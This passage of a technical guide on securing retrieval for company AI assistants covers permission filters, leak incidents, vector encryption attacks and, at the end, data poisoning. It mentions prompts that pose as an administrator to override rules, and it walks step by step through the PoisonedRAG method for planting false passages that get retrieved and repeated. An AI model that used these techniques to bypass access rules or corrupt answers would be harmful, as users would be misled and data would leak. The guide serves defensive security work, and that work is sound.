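| Post-filtering | Searches everything, then drops forbidden chunks | One copy | Returns too little when the nearest chunks are mostly forbidden |
| Pre-filtering | Restricts the search to permitted chunks | One copy, sometimes with extra links | A graph index may miss permitted chunks |
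| Separate index per tenant | Opens only that tenant's index | An extra copy for each additional tenant that shares a chunk | More copies to update and delete |
| Access-aware indexes | Opens indexes grouped by who may read them | Somewhat more than one copy | More complicated to build and maintain |

Post-filtering is the easiest method to build, but it works poorly for users like the contractor, who can read only 2% of the chunks. If permission is unrelated to relevance, an average of 0.2 of the ten nearest chunks survive the filter, and 82% of his questions (0.98 to the tenth power) return nothing. The system would have to fetch 500 chunks (10 / 0.02) to get ten permitted ones on average, and even then he would get fewer than ten about 46% of the time. Fetching 800 would reduce that to about 4%.

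An HNSW search doesn't normally go that far. A top-10 search usually keeps 50 to 200 candidates, according to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026). The paper multiplies both the number of results and the number of candidates by an inflation factor, which is the number of vectors in the index divided by the number the user may retrieve, rounded up. For the contractor the factor is 50, so a search that normally keeps 100 candidates has to keep 5,000.

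This calculation doesn't fit real questions well, because the contractor mostly asks about the machines whose manuals he may read. If he may read 60% of the chunks near his question, the system can expect to find ten permitted chunks by fetching 17. If he asks about injuries, the nearest chunks will be from accident reports and personnel files, the permitted share might be 0.1%, and the system would have to fetch 10,000. Permitted chunks also tend to appear together in the results, as do forbidden ones, because chunks of one document resemble each other and share an access list. A fixed allowance, such as always fetching five times as many chunks as needed, can therefore work in a demonstration but fail on an unusual question.

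Arceo and Narsing tested post-filtering with a fixed fivefold over-fetch and measured what share of the five best permitted chunks the search found. It found all of them in a collection of 100 chunks, 10% in one of 1,000, 1% at 10,000 and 0.2% at 50,000. Nothing leaked, and the filter added at most 3 milliseconds, but users would have got worse answers with no error message to explain why.

Pre-filtering avoids the waste and can be very simple when the permitted set is small. The database compares the question with each of the contractor's 20,000 embeddings, which takes about 31 million multiplications, or milliseconds on an ordinary processor. For larger sets, the database needs the graph, which links documents regardless of who may read them. If each node has 16 links and 2% of nodes are permitted, a node links to 0.32 permitted nodes on average, so a search that may visit only permitted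 nodes soon gets stuck.

Databases can let the search pass through forbidden nodes without returning them, or they can store more links per node. The ACORN method multiplies the length of each node's neighbour list by a chosen factor. With the factor of 12 that Han and colleagues used, the contractor would have about 3.8 permitted links per node.

### Separate and access-aware indexes

A separate index per tenant is the easiest arrangement to reason about. The contractors' embeddings take up 123 megabytes, 2% of the total, so the company could give outside contractors their own index with little extra storage. If the contractors' assistant has a key to that index only, a forgotten filter can't expose the accident report. Encrypting each tenant's data under its own key would strengthen the separation but impair search somewhat. With more indexes, the company also has more places to update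 a manual or erase a name.

Keeping a separate index for each group takes more storage when groups share documents, because each index needs its own copy. In a collection of 40,000 chunks, for example, contractors, safety staff and personnel staff might all be allowed to read 20,000 chunks of manuals, safety and personnel staff another 5,000 chunks of accident reports, and only personnel staff the remaining 15,000 chunks of staff files. The three indexes would hold 20,000 + 25,000 + 40,000 = 85,000 chunks.

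Han and colleagues measure this extra storage as storage amplification, the number of stored vectors divided by the number in the collection, which is about 2.1 here. Query amplification is the average work per query divided by what it would be if every role had an index of exactly what it may read. They call that ideal set of indexes the oracle, so its query amplification is 1 by definition. A single global index has a storage amplification of 1 but requires the most work per query. In their three test collections, the oracle's storage amplification ranged from 5.3 to 15.1. At the middle collection's ratio of 11.4, the pump manufacturer's million embeddings would grow from 6.1 to 70 gigabytes.

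Their own method, Veda, looks for a layout between these extremes. It groups documents that exactly the same roles may read into blocks, which in the example are the manuals, the accident reports and the staff files. It can then copy a block or merge two. Copying the accident reports into the staff files' index gives personnel one larger index, leaves the safety department's unchanged and raises the total to 45,000 chunks, a storage amplification of 1.125. Merging the two blocks would use no extra storage, but safety staff would then search 20,000 chunks to find the 5,000 they may read, an inflation factor of 4. Veda keeps making the change that saves the most search time per unit of storage until it reaches the storage limit or no change helps. It builds an HNSW index for each large group and scans the small ones directly.

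At query time, Veda searches the groups that contain only permitted chunks and records the distance of the tenth-best result. It then searches any mixed group normally, and widens that search only if it might still find a closer result.

| Method | Queries per second, 1 million image vectors | Queries per second, 2 million text vectors | Share of the true top 10 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global index with post-filtering | 24 | 5 | Falls to 0.90–0.93 on unfamiliar questions |
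| HoneyBee | 163 | 60 | Falls to 0.90–0.93 on unfamiliar questions |
| SIEVE | 865 | 492 | At least 0.99 |
| ACORN-1 | 2,118 | 1,105 | Below 0.40 |
| ACORN-γ | 1,290 | 285 | 0.94–0.97 |
| EffVeda | 1,913 | 2,121 | At least 0.99 |
| Veda | 2,024 | 3,010 | At least 0.99 |
| Oracle | 5,766 | 5,788 | At least 0.99 |

HoneyBee divides the collection by role, and SIEVE builds indexes for filters that were common in past queries. EffVeda is a version of Veda that is faster to build, taking 39 seconds for the image vectors instead of 709. The speeds come from searches that kept 100 candidates, with a storage limit of 1.1 for Veda and EffVeda. The last column comes from a separate test on the image vectors, in which the share of questions resembling material the asker could read ranged from none to all.

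Using 10% more storage made search about 80 times faster than the global index, but only about a third as fast as the oracle on the image vectors. The access rules were synthetic, with 82 roles for the image vectors and 87 for the text, and all the tests ran on a single Apple computer. The advantage also disappears for people who can read nearly everything. When a user's roles covered more than 80% of the collection, Han and colleagues sent the query to a filtered global index.

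Access-aware indexes make a filtered search faster and more complete, but they don't make a system more secure than a correct filter does. A company with a few thousand chunks or a handful of groups doesn't need them.

### What happened in the multitenant study

Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat tested whether filtering at search time stops leaks between tenants and how much overhead it adds. They built the filter into OGX, an open-source framework for AI applications. OGX tags documents with their owner during ingestion. By default, users can access a resource if they own it or have matching attributes, such as a team or project. OGX checks the access policy before the search and again on each chunk returned.

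The test had three invented tenants, finance, engineering and legal, with 100 documents each. In 300 probes, a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's material. Without the filter, 98–100% of the probes returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with it none did. The researchers also sent 90 prompts designed to make the system ignore its rules, for example by posing as an administrator. Without the filter, 62% or 80% of these prompts retrieved another tenant's data, depending on whether the server or the client ran the assistant's loop of model calls and searches. With the filter, none did, because wording that might change a model's behavior has no effect on a database filter.

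The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, including 14 to confirm the user's identity with the login server. The model took 3 to 7 seconds to answer.

Filtering gave the same protection whether the server or the client ran the loop, but a client that controls the loop can call an unfiltered search instead. Running the loop on the server prevents this. In this test, doing so also added about 3 seconds per answer, far more than the filter did.

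The zeros were expected, because the labels were correct by construction and a working filter always returns zero on correct labels. Arceo and Narsing also assume that a document's ownership tag never changes after ingestion. The study therefore shows that the software works and that the check adds little overhead, but it can't show how often a real company's labels are wrong or out of date.

### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

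Many applications apply the filter in their own code, and every new feature then has to remember it. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, can attach the rule to the table instead, with a feature called row-level security. Kumar (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Permission*, combines it with pgvector, an extension for vector search. A simplified version for the pump manufacturer might look like this:

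```sql
ALTER TABLE chunks ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE chunks FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY group_readers ON chunks
  FOR SELECT TO assistant
  USING (groups && string_to_array(
    NULLIF(current_setting('app.groups', true), ''), ','));

-- for each question from the contractor:
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL ROLE assistant;
SET LOCAL app.groups = 'contractors';
SELECT content FROM chunks
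  ORDER BY embedding <=> $1 LIMIT 10;
COMMIT;
```

The `&&` operator is true when two lists share an entry, so the policy lets a row through if the user belongs to at least one of the chunk's groups. The `SELECT` statement sorts by distance and doesn't mention permissions, because PostgreSQL adds the policy to every query the assistant role makes.

Kumar points out several ways to get this wrong. Without the `FORCE` line, the table's owner bypasses the policy. Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` privilege always bypass it, so the assistant must not connect as either. If the application doesn't set the groups, `NULLIF` turns the empty value into a null and the query returns no rows. Any session can change a setting like `app.groups`, so a model that can write its own SQL could add itself to the personnel group. The model should therefore call a fixed search function, and trusted software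 should set the groups.

Row-level security prevents the leak but can leave a query with too few results. By default, pgvector collects candidates from its HNSW index and applies the policy afterwards, so a request for ten rows may return one or none. Since version 0.8.0, it can continue scanning until enough rows pass or it reaches a limit, which is 20,000 scanned rows by default. If permission were unrelated to the question, the contractor would have about 400 permitted chunks among those 20,000, which is plenty. A user who may read only 100 of the million chunks would have about two, so an exact search of those 100 would work better.

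### When permissions go stale

If the company removes a group from a file's access list at nine in the morning and copies permissions to the retrieval database every midnight, that group can retrieve the file's chunks for another 15 hours. Copying more often shortens this delay. The application can nearly eliminate it by checking the user's permissions for the final ten chunks in the source system just before it builds the prompt. This takes ten extra lookups and only catches withdrawn permissions. A document that the user has just gained access to will stay missing until the next copy.

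Specialized indexes make updates harder. Han and colleagues outline how their indexes could be updated when a role loses access to a chunk. The chunk moves to a different block, and only the indexes that differ between the two blocks need to change. They list incremental maintenance after revocations as future work, so an operator shouldn't assume it is ready.

The company can test for stale permissions by creating a document with an invented valve number that appears nowhere else and letting a test account retrieve it. The tester then withdraws permission in the source system, repeats the question every minute, and records when the chunk stops appearing. The same test should be run after removing the account from its group. The company should also deliberately stop the permission feed and check that somebody notices, because a failed update otherwise looks the same as a day when no permissions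 changed.

### Assistants with more rights than their users

An assistant often reads the database through its own account, which can open every document, so it must check on each request which documents the user may see. If any code path skips that check, a user can retrieve documents through it that only the assistant should be able to open. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

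The fault is common in real products. GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies use to host their own source code, had a Copilot feature that summarized code changes. According to GitHub's vulnerability record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9132* (2026), a user could ask the feature to compare a repository they could read with a private one they couldn't, and it returned the differences without checking their access to the private one. The flaw affected every version before 3.21, and GitHub has issued fixes for release series 3.17 to 3.20.

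OSV's *Unauthorized File and Knowledge Base Content Access via RAG Vector Search* (2026) reports that in Open WebUI, an open-source chat interface, three of the five code paths leading to vector search made no authorization check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44560* (2026) reports that when a user attached a file, the software checked access before reading the whole file, but not in the default mode, where it searched the file for relevant chunks.

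Andrew Orr of the security company Tenable reported a related gap in the same product. Its knowledge base interface correctly denied a user access, but its retrieval interface returned the same content to anyone who knew the knowledge base's identifier. The gap also let anyone with the identifier write to the knowledge base. VulnCheck's *LobeHub 2.2.9* reports that LobeHub, another chat application, left the user's identity out of its semantic search query.

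An access test has to cover every route by which text can reach a prompt, including file attachments, summaries, exports and the API. For example, a tester can log in as a contractor and use each route to request a document that the contractor isn't allowed to read and that contains an invented valve number. Where the interface accepts a document identifier, the tester should supply it. The reply should be the same as for a document that doesn't exist, since a message like "access denied" reveals that the document exists. The tester should also inspect the retrieved chunks, because the model may receive a forbidden chunk without using it in the answer.

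### The Copilot Chat incident

Sometimes a company wants the assistant to have fewer access rights than its user. A manager may need to read a confidential email that the company doesn't want an AI system to process. Microsoft 365 lets administrators put a confidentiality label on such emails and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing them.

In January 2026 the policy stopped working for some of those emails. In service health advisory CW1226324, quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot Chat pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. Customers had reported the problem by 21 January, and the advisory is dated 3 February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential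 user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably include whole threads, and so other people's emails. Microsoft says it has fixed the error.

The emails were in the users' own folders, so the known facts don't show that anyone read another person's mail. The incident still matters to anyone who relies on labels, because the rule was set correctly but failed in two folders while working in the rest. An administrator who had tested it on one labelled email in the inbox would have concluded that it worked. It would be better to put a labelled message containing a different invented phrase in every folder, ask the assistant about each phrase, and repeat the test after each software update.

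### Caches shared between users

A permission check on the search doesn't protect answers that come from a cache. A missing check on cached results may have caused a 2025 leak between customers of Asana, which makes project management software. In May, Asana launched a server that let AI assistants query customers' projects. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one customer's data to users at another, and took the server offline, according to UpGuard (2025). There was no outside attack. Adversa AI, a security vendor, reports in *Asana AI Incident* that the server returned cached results without rechecking which organization was asking.

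The simplest remedy is a separate cache for each user, though it saves less work. A shared cache can store the identifiers of the chunks used to generate each answer, and reuse the answer only for users who may read all of them. Access to every chunk should be required because nobody can reliably tell which sentence came from which chunk. Conversation memory needs the same check at every turn. Otherwise, a safety officer who moves to sales during a conversation may continue to get answers from accident reports retrieved before the move.

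To test a cache, a tester can ask about the invented valve number from an authorized account until the system answers from the cache, then ask the same question and a paraphrase of it from the contractor's account. The tester can also run both accounts at the same time, because some faults appear only when requests overlap. Adversa AI lists the lack of such tests among the causes of the incident at Asana.

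### Graph searches that cross a boundary

Some systems add a knowledge graph to the vector search. Software creates a node for each entity (a person, product or place) and links it to the chunks that mention it. After the vector search, the system follows these links to collect related material. This helps with questions whose answer is spread over several documents, but the links can lead from a permitted chunk to a forbidden one.

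Suppose the contractor asks how to service the pump on line 3. The vector search applies the filter and returns a page of the manual, which he is allowed to read. The page links to the entity "line 3 pump", which links to the accident report. The system follows both links and adds the report to the prompt, although he is not allowed to read it. Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, traces the problem to the entity nodes, which have no owner because many departments mention the same things.

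Thornton counted how often ordinary questions brought at least one forbidden item into the prompt. The vector search was correctly filtered throughout and leaked nothing on its own.

| Collection | Questions that leaked with the graph | Forbidden items per question | Leaks after a check on each node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented company documents, 4 tenants | 334 of 350 (95%) | 16.0 | 0 |
| 50,000 Enron emails, 5 departments | 139 of 200 (70%) | 7.1 | 0 |
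| 887 sections of US company filings, 4 industries | 17 of 200 (9%) | 0.4 | 0 |

The leakage rate depends heavily on how often separate groups mention the same things, so the 95% figure may not hold for a typical company. Removing the deliberately shared names from the invented documents hardly changed the rate, because dates, sums of money and general terms also became entities and connected the tenants just as well. An attacker could plant documents to create more links, but this added little leakage in the test because the graph already leaked on nearly every question.

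The remedy is to apply the same policy to every node that the graph search reaches. This took less than a millisecond and reduced the average prompt for the invented company from 110 items to 56, still far more than the 10 that the vector search alone supplied. Thornton's software let the search run freely and then removed forbidden items from the result. A search that stopped at every node without an owner could never get from one chunk to another, which would make the graph useless. The labels must also come from the ingestion system, since an uploader who can label a document "public" can bypass the check.

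A company can test its own graph with two documents that mention the same invented valve number, only one of which the contractor may read. The contractor asks about the permitted document, and the tester checks whether the forbidden one appears in the assembled prompt. The test should also include two documents linked by a date or a sum of money, because checking only named people and products would have missed about half of the leaking questions in Thornton's invented company.

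## Encrypting vectors that must stay searchable

Permission checks do not stop someone who controls the server they run on. Encrypting the embeddings could hide them from that person, but ordinary encryption also prevents similarity search, which has to measure how close the question is to each chunk. A cipher such as AES turns two nearly identical embeddings into unrelated strings of bits, so comparing the strings does not show how similar the texts are.

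Most databases keep vectors searchable by encrypting the disk and decrypting the vectors before they search. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), the major vendors offer encryption only on disk and in transit. Weaviate, for example, recommends an encrypted storage volume, but the vectors stay readable in memory and through the query interface. Disk encryption therefore prevents a thief from reading a stolen drive without the key, but it does not prevent an intruder on the running server from reading the vectors.

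### Secret rotation

The simplest way to disguise vectors and still compare them is to multiply each one by the same secret rotation matrix. For example, a rotation of about 53 degrees turns every point (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

| Text | Embedding | After rotation | Distance from question, before and after | Similarity to question, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 |
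| Manual page | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| Accident report | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.89 | 0.6 |

The rotation changes all the coordinates but preserves distances and similarities, so the search still ranks the manual page first. The same holds in 1,536 dimensions. If R is the rotation matrix, then (Ra) · (Rb) = a · b for any two embeddings a and b, because RᵀR is the identity matrix. An attacker who doesn't know about the rotation gets misleading results. In the table, for example, the rotated question has the accident report's original coordinates.

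*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado et al., 2026) tested random rotation as a protection for 500 Wikipedia embeddings that were still on disk after a soft deletion. The study used Vec2Text to reconstruct text from the embeddings and scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reconstructions from the unprotected embeddings scored 0.207. Rotating the embeddings reduced the score to 0.073, and undoing the rotation raised it to 0.215.

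The score of 0.073 probably doesn't indicate a partial leak. When the same researchers added so much noise to embeddings that nothing of the original remained, Vec2Text still scored about 0.073, because it writes fluent, generic English that shares some words with almost any text. By this measure, the rotation protected fully against an attacker without the matrix but not at all against one who had it. The search software needs the matrix to rotate each question, so the matrix is often stored in a configuration file on the same server. Chakraborttii and colleagues assumed that an attacker who can read the stored index can also read that file. Keeping the matrix on another machine would block this route.

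An attacker can also work out the rotation from known pairs of original and rotated embeddings for the same text. In the two-dimensional example, one pair is enough. Anyone who knows that the manual page moved from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1) can calculate the angle and rotate every other vector back.

*SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) measured how many pairs this takes for embeddings of 192 numbers in a collection of 10,000 documents. With 10 pairs, the attacker's estimate of the rotation put the right document in the top ten for only 4% of the test vectors. With 50 pairs it did so for 92.5%, with 100 it always ranked the right document first, and with 192 it recovered the rotation almost exactly. In another test, an attacker with 100 pairs looked up protected vectors in a reference collection of 100,500 paragraphs and found the exact source paragraph 99.8% of the time when the collection contained it.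 This lookup would not find the accident report, which is in no public collection, but an attacker could still undo the rotation and run an inversion model on the report's embedding.

An attacker could get thousands of pairs from the pump manufacturer's published manuals by embedding them with the same model and matching them to stored vectors by the file names in the metadata. Pairs may not be necessary, since vec2vec works without them. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) also works without pairs and uses only linear transformations, which include rotations. This result is a good reason not to rely on a secret rotation, although it is not a test against one.

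Kurilenko's own design gives each region of the collection a separate rotation, so that pairs leaked at random are spread thinly across regions. This slows the attack, but there is no number of leaked pairs below which a record is safe. Changing the keys doesn't disguise the records either, because part of each vector and the length of the rest stay the same. Kurilenko could match at least 99.96% of the records that appeared in two releases with different keys.

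### Geometric access control

Rotations can also separate groups of users. If the manuals and the personnel files have different secret rotations, a contractor's question rotated with the manuals' key will land near relevant manuals, but its distance from a personnel file will not reflect that file's relevance.

Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, tested three schemes that can separate policies in this way, where a policy is a set of documents with the same access rule:

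- Trans-RAG gives each policy its own rotation, then adds noise and slightly bends the numbers.
- Key-parametrized augmentation uses one rotation for everybody and appends a marker for each policy.
- Distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE) scales the vectors and adds noise. In the version they tested, it also shuffles the coordinates with a secret key.

They also tested a combination of Trans-RAG and augmentation.

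Suppose every embedding has length 1, every policy's marker has length M, and the markers of different policies are perpendicular. Before the final rescaling, a question and a chunk under the same policy score their cosine similarity plus M², which is at least M² − 1. Under different policies they score at most 1. Every permitted chunk therefore ranks above every forbidden one if M² is greater than 2. With M = 2, permitted chunks score between 3 and 5 and forbidden ones between −1 and 1. This guarantees only the ranking, so if a user may read six chunks and the search returns ten, the other four will be forbidden unless the software also sets a minimum score.

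In tests on 3,600 medical documents under nine policies, every scheme kept all forbidden chunks out of the search results. An unprotected search returned at least one forbidden document for every question, and about 86% of all the chunks it returned were forbidden.

Nouyep and colleagues then gave an attacker known pairs from a policy the attacker had no right to read. With 200 to 400 pairs, the attacker could undo the protection well enough for searches to reproduce at least 80% of the true top ten. Neither longer embeddings nor combining two schemes raised the number of pairs needed. The attacker could also forge queries that the database treated as coming from an authorized user. This took 500 to 1,800 pairs for the schemes with a secret transformation per policy, and 200 to 300 for augmentation, whose shared rotation any user can learn from their own documents.

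These attacks assume a lot, because the user would have to get the pairs by colluding with the company that hosts the database, and a forger would also have to submit vectors directly. But the host can sort the stored vectors by policy without any pairs. Simple clustering recovered the nine groups almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 1.00 on a scale where 0 is chance, while clustering unprotected embeddings scored about 0. The host of the pump manufacturer's database could tell which vectors share an access rule, count them and watch how often people search them.

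So these schemes do the job of a permission filter, and a company that already has a well-tested filter gains little by adding one of them. They can also fail when moved to a different database. The published code for augmentation uses a marker value of one billion, which is meant for Euclidean distance. Under cosine similarity, rounding error hides the differences between chunks, and the search found only 2% of the right results.

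### Distance-preserving encryption

DCPE does not need to keep distances exactly. It multiplies each embedding e by a secret factor s and adds random noise:

c = s × e + noise

A setting called β determines how much noise to add. If one chunk is closer to the question than another by more than β, it stays closer after encryption, but smaller differences may be reversed. The host can search the encrypted vectors with ordinary software, including an HNSW index, without seeing the original vectors.

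Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues tested a DCPE scheme called SAP on 8.8 million passages in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026). It ran as fast as an unencrypted search, but the share of the true top ten it found fell from 93% with no noise to 82% with β = 0.5 and 70% with β = 1. At eight bytes per number, the pump manufacturer's embeddings would double in size to 12.3 gigabytes.

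The noise makes inversion harder, but the host can still see roughly which chunks resemble each other. It may be able to work out the topics of groups of similar chunks by comparing them with embeddings of public text. Each encrypted question also carries fresh noise, so a host that sees many similar questions can average the noise away.

A scheme called CAPRISE hides more of these relationships. According to *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026), it preserves the order of distances from a question to the chunks but deliberately not the order of distances among the chunks. This makes the ranking less accurate. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* reports that a CAPRISE search has to fetch 108 to 571 candidates to recover the top ten reliably.

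Even if the vectors were perfectly encrypted, the host could still see which records each search returned. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses these result lists. For each pair of records, it divides the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned at least one. Pairs with a high ratio tend to concern the same subject, so knowing the topics of a few records reveals the topics of many others. Given the result lists from 2,000 searches of news articles under DCPE and the topics of 1% of the records, the attack correctly assigned 84.2% of the other returned records to one of four topics, compared with 84.3% without encryption.

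The attack did worse with finer categories, at 46.9% for 21 medical subjects and 27.1% for 100 kinds of image. Each search in those tests also returned 100 records, many more than a typical RAG system fetches. This attack would not reveal the accident report's wording, but a host might use it to learn that a growing share of searches concern injuries.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply numbers without decrypting them. If the question's vector is (1, 2, 2) and the chunk's is (2, 1, 2), the host would multiply the matching encrypted entries, add the products and get an encrypted 8. Only the customer, who has the key, could read the result.

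This rules out HNSW, because a graph search has to know at each step which neighbour is closest, and the host can't read the scores. Most of these systems divide the collection into clusters instead. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, searched 1.39 billion image embeddings in this way:

1. The customer sends an encrypted question, and the host scores it against about 1,000 coarse clusters.
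2. The customer decrypts the scores and tells the host which 16 clusters to open.
3. The host scores the question against about 18,000 smaller clusters inside those 16, and the customer picks 32 or 64 of them.
4. The host scores the 45,000 to 90,000 embeddings in the chosen clusters, and the customer decrypts those scores and takes the ten best.

A search took about 6 seconds on one graphics processor and had the correct image in its top ten 90% of the time. A lighter version took 1.8 seconds and had the correct image there 78% of the time. These times exclude network delays and decryption by the customer. The prototype also kept the collection unencrypted and encrypted only the rows it needed, because storing everything encrypted would have taken at least 71 terabytes. At 51 kilobytes per embedding, the pump manufacturer would need 51 gigabytes for its million chunks, even after shortening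 each embedding to 128 numbers.

The host can see which clusters the customer opens, but not the question or the scores. An observer could reconstruct 72% of the neighbour relations between the coarse clusters from that alone. Opening extra clusters as decoys reduced this to about 2%, but only if the same decoys always accompanied the same cluster. If the decoys changed each time, an observer who saw a question repeated could discard the clusters that didn't recur.

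Cryptographic schemes built specifically for similarity search can be faster. Kermarrec and colleagues ran three of them on the same machine and collection as SAP.

| Method | What the host can still learn | Searches per second | Data sent per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | Everything | 48.7 | 3 KB |
| SAP, without noise | Distances between chunks, clusters searched | 53.4 | 6 KB |
| EMVP | Clusters searched | 12.0 | 126 MB |
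| BNTM | Clusters searched | 1.1 | 1.6 MB |
| Tiptoe | Neither the contents nor the clusters searched | 0.02 (estimated) | About 61 MB (estimated) |

The speeds are for searches that find 90% of the true top ten, except for Tiptoe, which found at most 28%. EMVP is only four times slower than an unencrypted search, which is fast enough for a company assistant. However, the 126 megabytes per question would need a fast connection, and EMVP's security depends on a newer mathematical assumption than BNTM's. BNTM can also detect a host that returns false scores, but this check made searches take 1.4 times as long in a smaller test.

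In all three schemes, the customer still has to fetch the text of the ten best chunks. If the same host stores the text, it can see which chunks the search selected, unless the customer hides the requests with another technique.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the host's staff can't read it even though they control the operating system. Before sending any data, the customer's software checks a signed statement from the chip about which program is running, a step called remote attestation. Inside the environment, the program searches ordinary vectors and can use HNSW.

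Running searches in a hardware-protected virtual machine slows them much less than homomorphic encryption does. *MemTrust* (2026) reports that HNSW searches took 15–20% longer under AMD's SEV-SNP. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a 6–7% slowdown for a complete retrieval pipeline under Intel's equivalent, TDX.

Protected memory is expensive for very large collections, so operators may keep most of the index on an ordinary disk. The host can then see which encrypted blocks each search reads, and may be able to infer the results from them. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) hides this pattern by moving blocks around and adding dummy reads. With one processor core and one disk, it handled about 70 searches per second on a 64-gigabyte index, at 12 milliseconds each. The pump manufacturer's 6.1 gigabytes of embeddings would fit in protected memory, so the manufacturer could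 do without Onyx.

Onyx's security proof assumes that the trusted environment is secure. It excludes physical attacks, forged attestation and side channels, which are clues such as timing or cache use that leak from a running processor. Kermarrec and colleagues point out that the customer is now trusting the chip maker. For more sensitive data, a company could combine trusted hardware with homomorphic encryption. In *Privacy-Preserving Product-Quantized Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Framework for Large-scale Datasets*, Saeki, Kawahara and Aman (2026) run the search in trusted hardware and keep the question and the data needed to rebuild the vectors under homomorphic encryption. They report more than 50 searches per second on collections of about a million vectors, compared with less than one for earlier purely homomorphic systems.

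### Choosing by adversary

| Adversary | What to use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk or backup | Disk and backup encryption, with the keys stored elsewhere | Anyone who gets into the running server |
| Curious cloud host | Trusted hardware, or a scheme like EMVP if the chip maker is not trusted | Side channels with trusted hardware; the clusters searched with EMVP |
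| Rival tenant | A permission filter or a separate index | Wrong permissions and forgotten code paths |
| Compromised administrator at the host | Trusted hardware with attestation, and keys that the host doesn't hold | Deleted data and interrupted service |
| Compromised administrator at the company | Keys in a separate service that this person doesn't run, and a second person's approval for changes | Anything this person can retrieve through the assistant |

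DCPE suits a company that wants to make it harder for the host to reconstruct text and doesn't mind if the host learns the topics. If the company also encrypts the text before upload and keeps the key, intruders like those in the Qdrant Cloud breach can't read the wording directly.

Before encrypting its vectors, a company should check where its language model runs. The model needs the retrieved chunks in readable form, so if the database host also runs the model on ordinary servers, the host will still receive the text of the ten best chunks with every question.

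## How poisoned documents get retrieved and change answers

Permission checks and encryption limit who can read a database, but they don't ensure that its contents are true. At the pump manufacturer, any supplier with an upload folder can add text that the software indexes the same night. Suppose a supplier wants the assistant to give a false pressure limit for the pump on line 3 and uploads a data sheet with the wrong figure. The attack succeeds only if the search ranks the planted text among the top-k chunks for the question and the model then repeats the wrong figure even if another chunk in the prompt contains the right one.

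Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*, which presents an attack designed to meet both. Let p be the planted text, q the question, D the knowledge base and a* the attacker's answer, with R and G again standing for the retriever and the generator. The two conditions are then:

p ∈ R(q, D ∪ {p})

G(q, R(q, D ∪ {p})) = a*

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer.

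### A text in two parts

A text that merely repeats the question will rank high but gives the model no answer. A passage that states a false answer may convince the model but rank too low to reach it. PoisonedRAG joins the two:

1. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer.
2. A language model writes a passage of about 30 words that presents the wrong answer as fact.
3. The attacker gives a model the question with only this passage as context. If the model doesn't produce the wrong answer, the attacker asks for a new passage. On average this took between one and three attempts.
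4. The attacker puts the question in front of the passage, which pulls the embedding of the whole text towards the embedding of the question.

The check in step 3 is easier than the real task, because in use the passage will usually appear alongside unpoisoned chunks. Zou and colleagues compensated by planting five texts for each question in systems that retrieved five texts at a time.

The experiments covered 100 questions in each of three public collections, which held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. The attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions when Google's PaLM 2 generated the answers, and on 97%, 93% and 92% with GPT-4. Success rates ranged from 88% to 98% for the other six models, which were GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The PaLM 2 system gave the planted answers more often than it had given correct answers before the attack, when its accuracy was 70–83%.

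The attacker needed no access to the retriever for these results. An attacker with the retriever's parameters can replace the copied question with optimized text, but on the smallest collection the PaLM 2 figure stayed at 97%.

Other attacks on the same collection show why both parts matter. Each row of the table is for five planted texts per question.

| What the attacker planted | Planted texts that the search retrieved | Attack success rate |
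|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Text optimized to steer the model, ignoring the search | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The third row is the most worrying for an operator because the attack involves no trick. A false statement on the right subject was enough in more than two thirds of cases, and in every case on one of the other collections.

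### Why a large collection gives no protection

Five texts among 2.7 million is about one in 536,000, which sounds too few to matter. But the search compares each chunk with the question separately, so a chunk's rank depends only on how many other chunks are closer:

rank(p) = 1 + the number of chunks c with sim(q, c) > sim(q, p)

Suppose the supplier's five planted chunks have similarities between 0.89 and 0.93 to the question about line 3, and the right page of the manual has 0.86. The planted chunks take ranks 1 to 5 and the manual page ranks sixth, so a top-5 search leaves it out and the model never receives the correct figure. If the company now adds nine million chunks about payroll, marketing and other machines, none of them has a similarity above 0.86, and the ranking stays the same. Only more material on that exact subject could push the planted chunks down, and it would have to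 match the question more closely than they do, even though they contain a copy of it.

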